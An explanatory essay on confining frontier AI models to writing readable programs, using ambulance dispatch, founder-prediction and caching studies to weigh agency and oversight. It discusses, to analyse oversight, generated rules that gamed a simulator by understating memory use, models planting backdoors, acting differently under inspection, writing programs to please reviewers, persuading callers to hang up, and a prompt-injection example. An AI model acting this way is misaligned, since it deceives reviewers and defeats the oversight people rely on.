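# Whether confining a frontier AI model to design work limits its agency

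## A model that writes programs and does not run them

Design-time confinement is a proposed rule under which a powerful AI model writes programs that people can read, and the programs then do the work without the model. The rule is meant to address a problem of trust, because nobody can follow in detail how the most capable AI models reach their answers, but a competent reader can follow a short program.

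Computer scientist Joar Skalse proposed this approach on 2 July 2023 in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. (An LLM, or large language model, is an AI model trained mainly on text.) Research groups have since built systems this way, more for cost, reliability and privacy than for safety. The safety case for the approach raises the questions of whether a model that only writes programs is less of an agent than one that acts directly, and whether it is less dangerous.

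### Why a frontier model is hard to trust directly

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Nearly all of them are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps, each of which tends to improve the network's score on example data. The finished network can hold a conversation or write software, but an engineer who opens the file finds only the numbers, with no line like "if the patient is allergic to penicillin, choose another drug".

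Developers therefore rely heavily on testing. People rate the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Testers also try to provoke bad answers (red-teaming) so that training can remove them. Skalse uses chess to show how weak the resulting assurance is. Suppose a developer wants to be sure that nobody can beat a chess-playing network within a certain number of moves. Testers can play against the network and train it against the wins they find, but there may still be a winning line that no tester thought of.

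Unfamiliar situations add to the difficulty. A network trained to collect coins in a game learned to go to the right, and one meant to detect criminality learned to detect smiles. According to Skalse, the training data in such cases fit several patterns, and the network gave far too much weight to the wrong one. Good training scores did not reveal the mistake. Even in familiar situations, a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which accuracy varied by up to 15% from run to run, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

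### The proposal

A mathematician can check a proof line by line without trusting whoever wrote it, but to know that a chess move is good, one must either trust the player or be good at chess. Much of what people want from AI is like the chess move, in that the answer is useful because nobody at hand could have produced or checked it.

Skalse lists three familiar ways to gain confidence in such an answer: check the answer itself, examine the network, or find grounds to trust the training that produced the network. The post adds a fourth, which lengthens the chain between training and answer by one link:

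training → network → readable program → output

The network writes a program that chooses chess moves, instead of choosing the moves itself. A person who reads the program and finds it sound can rely on its moves even if they don't trust the network and couldn't judge each move themselves.

The post's other example is medical advice. Suppose a developer wants a model never to recommend homeopathy. After training and red-teaming, the developer can be reasonably sure that it probably won't, but cannot try every possible question. The alternative is to have the model write an expert system, a program that reaches its advice through explicit rules. Every recommendation then comes from some rule, so a reader or a checking tool can go through the rules and may be able to establish that no input leads to homeopathy. The program may still recommend the wrong antibiotic, and somebody has to check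 for that separately.

The medical program is an artifact, a finished product of a model's work that runs, or that people use, without the model. Rule sets, proofs and small readable models can also be artifacts. The generator is the frontier model that writes the artifact. Design time is when the generator and its human overseers write and test the artifact, and run time is when the artifact does its job.

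Skalse accepts that the proposal still requires building a powerful opaque model. That model must be disposed to write the program without planting a backdoor (a concealed function that some later input sets off) that reviewers would miss. Skalse expects this to be much easier to ensure than good behavior from a system acting on its own. One of Skalse's reasons is that writing software requires no lasting goals, but whether that is true depends on how much planning a good program takes.

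A more basic worry is that for many tasks no readable program may perform well. Strong chess play seems to involve valuing odd features of a position only because they tend to accompany winning, and a long list of such features explains little. Skalse concedes that competitive programs would probably need some unreadable components, at least in some fields. A chess program could combine an ordinary written search through possible moves with a small network that scores the positions. The opaque part would then be much smaller than a single network that chose every move. Skalse also argues that a rule doesn't need a deep justification to be intelligible. "When solving a maze, try starting from the end" makes sense even to someone who doesn't know why it works.

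The post also has an answer for the hardest tasks, such as a chief executive's job. If no readable program could do that job, then research that tries to make a network's inner workings understandable must fail there too, since success would produce such a program. This argument works against the goal of understanding a network completely. It is weaker against more modest research, because a tool that only detected when a network was concealing something would be valuable without amounting to a readable program for running a company.

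### Rules about start-up founders

One example comes from venture capital, where investors try to predict which founders will succeed. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write rules for making this prediction. They used 4,500 anonymised founder profiles from a test that Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VCBench*. A founder counts as successful if the company sold or went public at more than $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. In the data, 9% of founders met this definition.

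The generator received a description of the data fields, eight sample rules and 120 example founders, half of them successful. It wrote 30 rules, each a single Python expression that comes out true or false for a given founder. One of the sample patterns asks whether the founder attended a top-50 university and has already sold a company or taken one public. Ordinary software ran every rule on all 4,500 founders and discarded any that did no better than the base rate, could easily have arisen by chance, or matched fewer than 1% or more than 50% of founders. A logistic regression, which here amounts to a weighted sum of the rules that apply, combined the survivors into one prediction. In a second round the generator saw how its rules had performed and which groups of founders they failed to separate, and wrote 30 more. After that the rules made every prediction and the model made none. (The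 abstract speaks of a single call to the model, but the system it reports used one call per round.)

Three measures describe the result. Precision is the share of the founders picked who really succeed. Recall is the share of successful founders who get picked. The F0.5 score combines them into one number and, as Chen and colleagues put it, weights precision twice as heavily as recall, because backing a failure costs an investor more than missing a success:

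F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules after round one | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Rules after round two | 37.5% | 16.3% (as printed) | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
| o3 | 43.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.8% | 46.4% | 18.2% |
| Leading venture firms | 23.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| Y Combinator (a start-up accelerator) | 14.0% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
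| Random choice | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The final rules, which Mahesh and colleagues describe as outperforming GPT-4o, beat it by 7.5 points on precision but fall slightly short of it on F0.5. The first-round rules beat GPT-4o on F0.5. GPT-5, which the paper also discusses, reached a precision of about 59% but an F0.5 of only about 16%, because it picked so few founders.

The printed recall for the final rules looks like an error. A precision of 37.5% and a recall of 16.3% would give an F0.5 of about 29.8%, not the reported 25.0%. If the F0.5 is right, recall was nearer 11%. That would fit the second-round rules being narrower, since the statistically significant ones matched 5.8% of founders on average, against 18.2% in the first round. The most precise rule, about experience in cybersecurity, matched 0.38% of founders, or about 17 people, of whom about ten succeeded. Under the paper's own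 1% floor, such a rule should not enter the final model.

The scores probably also overstate the rules' performance somewhat, because the filter that chose the rules used the outcomes of all 4,500 founders, including those on whom the regression was later tested. The paper compares the rules with other models but not with GPT-5.2 itself answering founder by founder, which would show what is lost by having it write rules instead. The experiment does show that a few dozen readable rules can compete with some well-known models on this task, and that an investor can trace any prediction to the rules behind it. The task also suits the method, because founder profiles come as structured fields. The paper lists as a limitation that patterns hidden in free-text job descriptions may need a different approach.

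Trooskens and colleagues define "compiled AI" as a system in which a model writes code once, every program must pass checks for security, syntax, execution and accuracy, and the model stays out of the control flow afterwards. On 400 requests that required choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs, the compiled programs completed 96% with no model running. Scanned invoices were messier, so the compiled program controlled the sequence of steps but called the model to read the fields, through a request whose form the program fixed in advance. Its accuracy on key fields matched that of the model working directly, at 80.0%. Only the first of these systems strictly confines the model to design work, since the second still uses it at run time, though in a narrow role.

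The same separation can be used to protect privacy. The system in *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) has a model write data-analysis code so that the model never receives the data. Models can also write programs that control a running system. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used models to write rules for web caching (which files to keep close at hand) and congestion control (how fast a computer should send data into a busy network). The congestion rules run inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and the caching rules beat established ones on standard test data.

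### An invented example: dispatching ambulances

Suppose a city's ambulance service uses a frontier model to help decide which ambulance goes to which call. The service could arrange the work in three ways.

- Arrangement A: the model decides each dispatch live. It reads the caller's details, the positions of the crews and the state of the traffic, and names an ambulance, which sets off.
- Arrangement B: the model writes a short dispatch program once. It studies past calls and produces, say, forty lines of code that estimate each free crew's driving time, send the nearest crew to a cardiac arrest and hold one crew back for the far side of the river. Staff read the program, test it on last year's calls and install it. The model has no part in any later dispatch.
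- Arrangement C: the model rewrites the program whenever conditions change. A bridge closes or a hospital stops taking emergencies, and the model writes a new version, which replaces the old one.

C is hardly different from B if there is a new version every year, but it begins to look like A if there is one every few minutes.

Whether the model in B or C is less of an agent than the model in A depends on which aspect of agency and which period one considers. Agency here means the degree to which a system pursues goals by its own choices. The model in B is absent when the phone rings and cannot respond to anything that happens afterwards, so during that period it exercises less agency than the model in A. But it may have spent days at design time running simulations, dropping one plan and trying another, all of which involves choices in pursuit of a goal.

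Whether the model is less dangerous in B or C depends on what its output does to people, how often, and whether anyone is in a position to catch a mistake. An arrangement with less agency at run time can therefore do more harm. If the program in B gives low priority to any call without a street number, it delays help to every such caller until somebody notices, even though nothing in the running program deliberates or wants anything. The model in A might have misjudged one of those calls and handled the next one well.

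Conversely, a model that explores thousands of designs over a week and plans its work skilfully does little damage if its only output is a forty-line program that the dispatchers read and reject. But a model with an internet connection and permission to run its own code can cause harm before any ambulance program exists.

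## Which parts of agency the restriction changes

Researchers have no agreed test for whether something is an agent, so whether a model that only writes programs counts as one depends on the definition used. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that computer scientists have used the word in conflicting ways since the 1970s and that leading AI companies still do. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a person's behalf, while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A model that writes an ambulance dispatch program in reply to one prompt fits OpenAI's description fairly well and Anthropic's badly.

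Older definitions of an agent are looser. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven from computer science. The one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. By that standard even the forty-line dispatch program is an agent, since it takes in calls and sends out crews. A more useful question is which features of agency increase or decrease when an organisation allows a model only to write programs.

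### Four characteristics

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination. They don't draw a line between agents and other systems.

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how. A search engine needs its user to type each query and pick out each paper, whereas a more agentic system needs only a topic and returns a finished literature review.
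- Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no human in between. Software that places stock orders has a great deal of it, and software that recommends trades to a broker has much less.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if its designers built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective. A video recommender that maximises viewing time is strongly goal-directed. A spelling checker that underlines words missing from a list hardly is.
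- Long-term planning is the degree to which designers built or trained a system to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead. A chess program plans when it gives up a knight now to win ten moves later. A program that labels photographs one at a time does not.

Consciousness and moral responsibility are not on the list. Chan and colleagues set consciousness aside and stress that calling a system agentic does not shift blame from the people who built it. They also avoid "autonomy" as a single measure. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agentic, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them.

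Directness depends on what people connect the model to, whereas goal-directedness, planning and the ability to manage without detailed instructions depend mostly on the model and its task. An ambulance service can therefore change a model's directness in an afternoon without altering its parameters.

### Scoring the ambulance service

The table shows ratings for the frontier model in each of the three arrangements for dispatching ambulances. Chan and colleagues offer no scale, so the ratings are rough judgments.

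| Characteristic | A: model decides each dispatch live | B: model writes the program once | C: model rewrites the program as conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Medium. "Answer this call" leaves the model to weigh distance, traffic and urgency, but the answer has to be one of the free crews. | High. "Write the best dispatcher" leaves it the rule, the data and the tests. | High, as in B, and more so if the model also judges when conditions have changed. |
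| Directness of impact | High. A crew sets off and nobody reviews the choice. | Low. Staff read, test and install the program before it affects anyone. | Low if staff review each version, high if versions install themselves. |
| Goal-directedness | High. The aim is to get help to the sickest callers fastest. | High. The aim is the same. | High. The aim is the same. |
| Long-term planning | Medium. Sending a crew now changes who is free in ten minutes. | Medium. Design choices constrain one another, and the rule has to work for months. | Medium, as in B, for each version. |

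The clearest change from A to B is that the model acts less directly, because staff install the program it designs. Once the program is installed, though, a call comes in and a crew goes out with nobody reviewing the choice, so the program's impact is as direct as the model's was in A. The fall in the model's own directness also depends on how much staff review the program. If they install it unread, nobody exercises judgment between the model's work and a crew's dispatch.

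The restriction doesn't change the model's goal-directedness, because it limits what the model may produce without changing its objective. It doesn't change the model's ability to plan either, although experiments are needed to determine how much planning a good program takes.

The restriction may increase underspecification. Suppose there are ten crews and a thousand kinds of call. The model in A picks one of ten crews for each call, while the model in B picks one of 10^1000 possible dispatch rules, because a rule assigns a crew to every kind of call. Forty readable lines can express only a small fraction of those rules, and the model in A would make just as many choices over a thousand different calls. But in B a single instruction delegates all the choices at once, before anyone has seen a result. Chan and colleagues connect this kind of latitude with agency. They argue that a more agentic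 system searches a larger space of solutions and may find ones that no person would have found, such as a baffling move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Such solutions are attractive, but they are also the hardest for a reviewer to judge.

Strictly, the definition of underspecification concerns how well a system *can* manage without instructions. That ability is the same in A and B, although the service uses it more in B. The people who set the task can also take back much of the latitude, as Mahesh and colleagues did by giving sample rules and a fixed format to the model that wrote the founder rules. A generator with a brief that tight may have less latitude than a model that answers emergency calls.

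### Agency, capability, authority and danger

People often confuse agency with capability (what a system can do), authority (what its owners permit it to do), and danger (how much harm it is likely to cause).

A program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence does something no biochemist can do by hand, but it has little agency because it takes one input, returns one answer and leaves the rest to people. An AI shopping assistant that often orders the wrong items has low capability but high agency, because it works from a vague brief and can spend money with a credit card.

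In ordinary workplaces, a competent employee may still lack the authority to act without a signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction between capability and authority to AI at the oil company ExxonMobil. It rates each system from 1 to 5 on what it can do and, separately, on how much autonomy the company allows it. One system helps engineers who face about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It can carry out analytical tasks by itself, which puts it at capability level 3, but the company holds it at permission level 2, where it only advises, because a reviewer can catch a bad recommendation but nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Another system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, has capability level 4 and permission level 3, because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other data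 that depend on it.

Design-time confinement is this sort of limit on authority. It doesn't make the model less capable, and whoever imposed it can lift it. It also doesn't fit neatly on the permission scale. The model in arrangement B sits at level 2, as an adviser whose advice is a program. The program then runs at something like level 4, where nobody supervises individual steps and failures come from errors of design. Yet the program can do so little that it belongs at capability level 1, and under the framework's table a system at that level may have no more than permission level 1. Zheng and colleagues note elsewhere, however, that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope. Confinement gives the program freedom on those terms, just as people let thermostats run unsupervised.

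Something can also have authority with almost no agency. A standing order at a bank moves money every month with its owner's full permission. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) describes the general case, a scheduled automation rule that has an explicit mandate from the person it serves but does not meet the minimum for an agent.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish agency from autonomy, which they define as the extent to which designers intend a system to work without its user's involvement. A system whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, because there is little it can do. But it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background and nobody checks the sums. An installed dispatch program is similar, with little agency and a lot of autonomy.

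A system also doesn't need much agency to be dangerous. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. The harm came from many small decisions that pushed rents in the same direction, none of which would have looked alarming alone. Conversely, a program that learns a board game by playing against itself can do nothing worse than lose, yet Ferreira classes it as a fully autonomous agent, with its own goals and nobody to answer to.

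### From "less direct" to "safer"

The safety case for confinement tends to rely on an argument with three steps:

1. The rule puts people between the model's output and the world, so the model's impact is less direct.
2. A system with less direct impact is less agentic.
3. A less agentic system is safer.

The claim about directness holds for the program the model is meant to produce, but it may not hold for what the model does while writing it. A generator that only answers a prompt with text, as in the founder experiment, can affect things only through that text. But many generators now work as coding agents, which run commands and edit files as they go, and some can access the internet.

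*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counts a product as an agent if it works with little supervision, makes at least three tool calls by itself in pursuit of a broad goal, has write access to a computer, and can adapt to new tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, qualifies because it can do general work by writing and running code. A generator that takes one prompt and returns one program would not meet the tool-call and write-access criteria. The same model can meet all four criteria when it writes the same program as a general-purpose coding agent, even if reviewers later reject the program.

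Whether a less direct system is also less agentic depends on the other three characteristics. One system is clearly more agentic than another if it is at least as high on all four characteristics and higher on at least one. So if directness falls and nothing else changes, agency falls. If underspecification rises at the same time, the two systems can't be compared without weighting the characteristics, and Chan and colleagues give no weights. The argument for confinement still holds if the brief is specific enough that the generator has no more latitude than before. But if a model's instructions are "write the best dispatcher", it doesn't follow that confinement reduces its agency.

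Less agency plausibly means less danger, all else being equal, but a change from A to B alters other things too. Suppose the model in A and the program in B each misjudge 1% of 100,000 calls a year, so that 1,000 callers get the wrong response either way. The program's errors, like the one about missing street numbers, fall on the same sort of caller each time, but a reviewer can find the faulty line and end the problem with one correction. The model's errors in A are scattered, with no single fault to correct. Easier correction is a good reason to prefer B, but it comes from the program being readable and behaving the same way each time, not from reduced agency.

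In the original edition of *The AI Agent Index*, a survey of 67 systems, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) observed that chatbots often do harm through people who act on their output, while agentic systems can do harm directly, for instance by hacking websites on their own. Staufer and colleagues repeated the contrast almost word for word a year later. Confining a model to design work makes it more like a chatbot in this respect. This reduces the risk of harms that need a system to act by itself, such as probing a website and changing tactics when an attack fails, provided the model has no other route to the internet.

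But both editions illustrate the harm a model can cause through people with the same example, a person who deploys malicious code that the model wrote. Under design-time confinement, deploying code that a model wrote is the normal way of working. The restriction stops the model from acting directly, so all of its influence passes through people, and safety depends on whether reviewers notice what is wrong with a program. Reviewers have an advantage over most chatbot users because they know they are there to check, but their job is harder if the model is better at programming than they are.

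In some current products, people closely supervise the design stage but not what happens later. Staufer and colleagues describe business platforms on which people build automated workflows. The customer sets the triggers, actions and limits by hand, with AI suggestions on eight of the thirteen platforms, so the AI has little autonomy during design. Once the customer switches the workflow on, an incoming email or a change in a database can start it with no human involved. These workflows usually contain a model, so they are not cases of confinement, but they are similar in that human attention comes at the start and the finished product then acts alone.

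### Do later schemes give a different verdict?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose four dimensions of agency: autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. Efficacy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, but it combines how much the system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A simulated environment counts least and a physical one most. A "mediated" environment, in which a system affects the outside world only through human intermediaries, falls between them.

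Leaving aside systems that can only observe, which score zero, their matrix of scores reduces to a sum:

efficacy = impact + environment − 1

Constrained impact counts as 1, intermediate as 2 and comprehensive as 3. A simulated environment counts as 1, a mediated one as 2 and a physical one as 3. The score is the sum of the two numbers minus 1. If crews in arrangement A go wherever the model sends them, the environment is close to physical, and with intermediate impact the model scores 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. In B, the staff's decision to install makes the environment mediated, so the score falls to 3. If the service then lets the program run dispatching for the whole region, impact may rise to comprehensive, which would return the score to 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as a rough guide whose weights may need adjusting, so the arithmetic is only illustrative. It still shows how easily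 wider use can cancel the benefit of human mediation.

Their wording is also ambiguous about what counts as a human intermediary. They count an environment as mediated if a human's interpretation, decision *or action* turns the output into an effect. Paramedics drive the ambulances in arrangement A, so on a strict reading A is mediated too, and confinement changes nothing on this dimension. A and B differ on this dimension only if an intermediary has to judge the output rather than simply obey it.

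On the other dimensions, the results resemble those from Chan and colleagues' list. Autonomy falls by about one level because the model in B relies on people to make the critical decision to install. Goal complexity and generality don't change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools above ChatGPT-3.5 on both goal complexity and efficacy. A confined coding agent would combine something like Claude's ability to break a hard goal into parts with efficacy closer to ChatGPT-3.5's. They stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, which is another reason to rate the arrangement as well as the model.

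Ferreira's scheme departs further from that of Chan and colleagues. It requires an agent to have five elements, at least in part: a standing intention, perception of its situation, appraisal of how much that situation matters, selection of behaviour within limits, and revision based on results. The appraisal must draw on something the system maintains, such as a memory or a forecast of its action's effects, and must weigh the situation instead of testing a fixed condition. The dispatch program does not qualify because it only tests conditions and does not revise itself. Ferreira's scheme would class it with a scheduled automation rule, which acts under a mandate without being an agent. Whether the program inherits any agency from the process that made it is a separate question, which depends on a causal definition of agents. A coding agent qualifies because it sees the results of its own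 tests, revises, and weighs the consequences before taking a risky step.

None of Ferreira's five elements concerns whether a system acts on the world directly or through a human. On Ferreira's account, then, confinement changes a coding agent's mandate but leaves it just as much an agent while it writes. By Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, however, a fall in directness lowers agency if nothing else changes. The two accounts disagree about what the word "agency" should cover. Chan and colleagues count exposure to the world because they want to anticipate harms, while Ferreira leaves it out because it doesn't bear on how a system organises its behaviour.

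Ferreira reports no experiments, and a single element can decide whether a system counts as an agent. A chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations falls short of the minimum only because it lacks appraisal. An assistant with the same scores on everything else meets it if its memory and forecasts shape what it does before it uses a tool. A generator that answers one prompt with one program resembles the chatbot. Its developers could make it an agent, in Ferreira's sense, by giving it that kind of memory and foresight, even if the ambulance staff still read every program as before.

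## What the model gives up once its program runs without it

The best argument for confining a model to design work is that mistakes do less harm at design time than at run time. A generator that tries a bad dispatch rule in a simulation can discard it and try another, but a live system that sends the wrong ambulance leaves a crew across the river when the next call comes in. Confinement keeps the opaque model in the design stage and leaves run-time decisions to a program that people have read.

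### Selecting and steering

AI safety researcher Abram Demski calls these two situations selection and control in *Selection vs Control* (2019). In selection, a search tries many candidates, scores them and outputs the best. In control, a system senses and acts along a single path through the world, and every action affects the outcome.

Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, a search method that starts from some candidate, makes a small random change and keeps it if the score improves. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that worsens the score, to avoid getting stuck on the first decent candidate. To place ten ambulance stations on a map, it might try a million layouts and calculate the average driving time for each. Most of the layouts can be terrible, because the program outputs only the final one.

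A heat-seeking missile is a control process. Its sensors track the target, and its fins adjust its course. It flies one path, and every turn affects which turns are still possible. It gets partial feedback along the way, but the full result comes too late to act on.

A model confined to design work selects a program, which then controls the system without it. In arrangement B, the model can try hundreds of dispatch rules on last year's calls while nobody is waiting for an ambulance. The installed program gets only one attempt at each real call, and each dispatch changes which crews are free for the next.

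Some controllers are much more like agents than others. Demski's examples run from a bottle cap, which does its job without sensing anything, through a thermostat, a plant and a guided missile, to a chess program. A thermostat corrects the temperature when it drifts. A chess program considers many moves before making one, so it is a controller with a selection process inside it. Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. The forty-line dispatch program is close to the thermostat, since it receives a call, applies a formula and sends a crew.

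Simple controllers may also fail in a less dangerous way. Demski's post was a response to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). A co-author of that paper replied beneath the post that, in unfamiliar conditions, a system that searches will still find options that score well on its objective, whereas a controller without search is more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had little confidence in this argument. If it is right, a dispatch program in a flood might send crews down roads that are under water, which is bad but obvious. In the same flood, a capable model with a slightly wrong objective, such as closing calls quickly, might pursue it effectively, perhaps by persuading callers to hang up.

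### What the model can no longer do

Once the program is running, the model that wrote it can't respond to events. Suppose a fire closes the river tunnel. The model in arrangement A could learn this from a caller and send the next crew over the bridge. The model in B finished its work months ago, and the program keeps using the driving times it has. This inflexibility can hurt callers, but it also protects them, because the model can't exploit the confusion.

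The model also loses the chance to behave differently when people are watching. A model that makes live decisions might behave well during an inspection and badly afterwards. A program can do that only if its code contains the condition, such as a line that checks the date or looks for a test account, and a reviewer can find that line. Staff can also learn more from testing a program than from testing a live model. When Trooskens and colleagues ran both on identical inputs, the compiled programs reproduced their output every time and the live model did so 95% of the time. If staff delete a rule or switch the program off, the model cannot work around the change or talk anyone out of it.

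Users' messages no longer reach the model either, so it is less exposed to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. A caller might tell the model in A that a supervisor has ordered every crew to one address. The program in B reads a location and a category of emergency, and it would not treat that claim as an order. People can still game the rules, for instance by claiming chest pain to get the fastest crew. An attacker could also plant instructions in the records that the model studies at design time, though these would have to change the program, which staff then read.

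People gain time to review the model's work when its program runs without it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as missile guidance and financial trading, but not strategic ones, which are less urgent and have higher stakes. He adds that an AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could instead suggest excellent options. A strategy that people choose slowly can still include fast responses. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which allows for immediate retaliation. Similarly, an ambulance service can take a month to approve a program that picks a crew in milliseconds, provided that new versions don't arrive faster than staff can read them.

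The month is less useful if the generator learns to write programs that look good to reviewers. Drexler recommends scoring advice by the results it would produce if people followed it, regardless of how likely they are to do so. Suppose program X would save 60 seconds per call and has a 50% chance of getting past the staff, while program Y would save 40 seconds and has a 90% chance. The expected saving is 30 seconds for X and 36 for Y. Rewarding the generator for seconds actually saved therefore favours Y, along with anything that makes a program more reassuring. Scoring each program in a simulator, as if staff had installed it, favours X and gives the generator no reason to manipulate anyone. Drexler warns that competition may push companies towards the first kind of reward, because sales depend on appeal.

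Drexler claims that systems well beyond human ability could safely do design work. In his proposal, one component discusses what the client wants and another turns that into a technical specification. Others generate, simulate and score designs. Designs that pass a screening compete with rival designs before anyone builds them. No component has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world, and Drexler expects developers' pressure for efficiency to remove anything a component does beyond its task.

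The argument predates today's coding agents, which can do all of these jobs in one session with one general model. It also depends on sound scores, since a flawed score can reward unwanted behaviour.

### Narrowing what the program can do

A model still has influence when its program runs without it, so a program that can do anything restores much of the agency that confinement removed. Trooskens and colleagues let the model write only 20 to 50 lines of decision-making code, which go into templates that engineers have already tested and that handle tasks such as database access and retries.

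In *VULCAN*, a follow-up to their work on caching rules, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) tested how narrow such a slot should be. The rules decided which item to discard when a cache was full. The team scored them on ten sets of recorded requests against a simple policy that discards the oldest item first.

| What the model could write | Problems in the resulting code | Improvement of the best rule over the simple policy |
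|---|---|---|
| Any code, over fifty rounds of proposing and testing | Several rules, including the best, understated their memory use | 1.2% to 13.66%, after the researchers repaired the rules |
| Any code, as a coding agent, in ten separate runs | Four rules altered counters they should only have read, and one released the same memory twice | 0.2% to 23% |
| Only the final choice among eight items that a standard rule had picked | None | 0.05% to 7.76%, against 0.04% to 7.53% for the standard rule alone |

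Flaws like the understated memory use undermine Drexler's expectation. The rules reported using 16 bytes per item but used up to 40, so the simulator let in more items than the cache could hold, and the scores rose. The search rewarded this because a selection process keeps whatever scores best. Running the code did not reveal the double release of memory, a bug that can crash a program, because it never occurred during testing. Both experiments used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

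Dwivedula and colleagues responded with Vulcan, a framework that gives the model more freedom than the third option and much less than the first two. The model writes a function that either scores each candidate, so that other code can rank them, or computes a single number, such as how many servers to run. It can also choose from a library of ready-made statistics, such as moving averages. Engineers write all the code that collects data or carries out decisions. The model has to use Anvil, a small programming language without pointers, arrays, recursion or unlimited loops, so its functions can't corrupt memory, leak it or run forever, as long as the trusted library they call is sound.

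Vulcan's restrictions often do little harm, but they can rule out good programs. One test involved scheduling cloud computing jobs on either cheap machines, which the provider may take back at any time, or reliable machines at full price. Vulcan's scheduler saved 1.7 times as much as the best scheduler from an unrestricted search with the same budget. In a harder version, where jobs could also move between regions, Vulcan's scheduler saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search's. Vulcan required one function to decide whether to move and another to decide where, so the first could not choose to move because an attractive region was available.

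Anvil's guarantees cover crashes but not judgment, so a dispatch rule that always ranked one district last would pass. Somebody still has to read the rules, and Vulcan makes that easier because every rule has the same form and uses the same listed inputs. The engineers wrote one 74-line template for caching and reused it for 32 different rules. But even a short rule may be puzzling. One multiplies a bonus for recently discarded items by 1,000, and a reader can't tell from the code why that number works. Longer generated code can be even harder to follow. Trooskens and colleagues' programs averaged 23.8 on a measure of the number of separate paths through the code, compared with 8 for code that people write.

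Automatic checks therefore matter too. If a program fails any of Trooskens and colleagues' four checks, the model gets the errors and tries again. In the function-calling test, every program passed the syntax and execution checks, but 16 gave wrong answers. Only the accuracy check, which compares outputs with known correct ones, caught them. The security check was weaker and found 15 of 20 programs with known vulnerabilities.

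Another way to limit the model is to keep the data from it, as Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot do in *Metadata-Driven AI*. One example uses a 1.2-megabyte table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife. The model receives only a description of the table, about 4 kilobytes long, and writes a short program that ranks species by the damage they caused. The program runs on the user's computer, and the answer (Canada geese, at $15.4 million) goes to the user, not the model. The program has no direct network access, and any request to an outside service must go through a gateway with a list of approved services. In a stricter version, instead of writing code, the model fills in a short specification, such as "group by species, add up the costs, show the top five", and trusted software carries it out.

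Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary has gaps. The description contains some real values, and a user may paste data into a request. For documents such as bank statements, the model has to see a complete sample. Feedback is the most useful gap, because a model that receives error messages and logs can repair its program, but logs may contain data. Their system doesn't send the model this feedback unless the application enables it. The more feedback a model receives on how its program performs in use, and the more often it may respond, the more its position resembles a controller's.

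### When each trial costs something

The generator does more than select. Demski points out that a clever search has to decide which candidate to try next, and can't recover the time and computing power it uses on a poor one. The search is therefore itself a control process that aims to find a good answer quickly. If trials took no time or computing power, a generator could test every candidate. If they took an extremely large amount, it would have to commit to one design without testing it first, which is pure control.

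In the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in decision theory, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Demski classes the problem as control because the gambler wins or loses real money on every play. It still resembles selection, since the odds never change and earlier plays therefore don't affect later ones.

A generator that tests a dispatch rule on last year's calls uses some computing time. If it tests the rule by running one district's ambulances for a week, a bad rule can harm patients. Even a process that Demski counts as selection can do harm, since natural selection tests organisms by whether they survive. Confinement keeps its advantage if the trials affect only the developer's own computers and people, not the generator, set the budget, because the generator then steers nothing outside its experiments.

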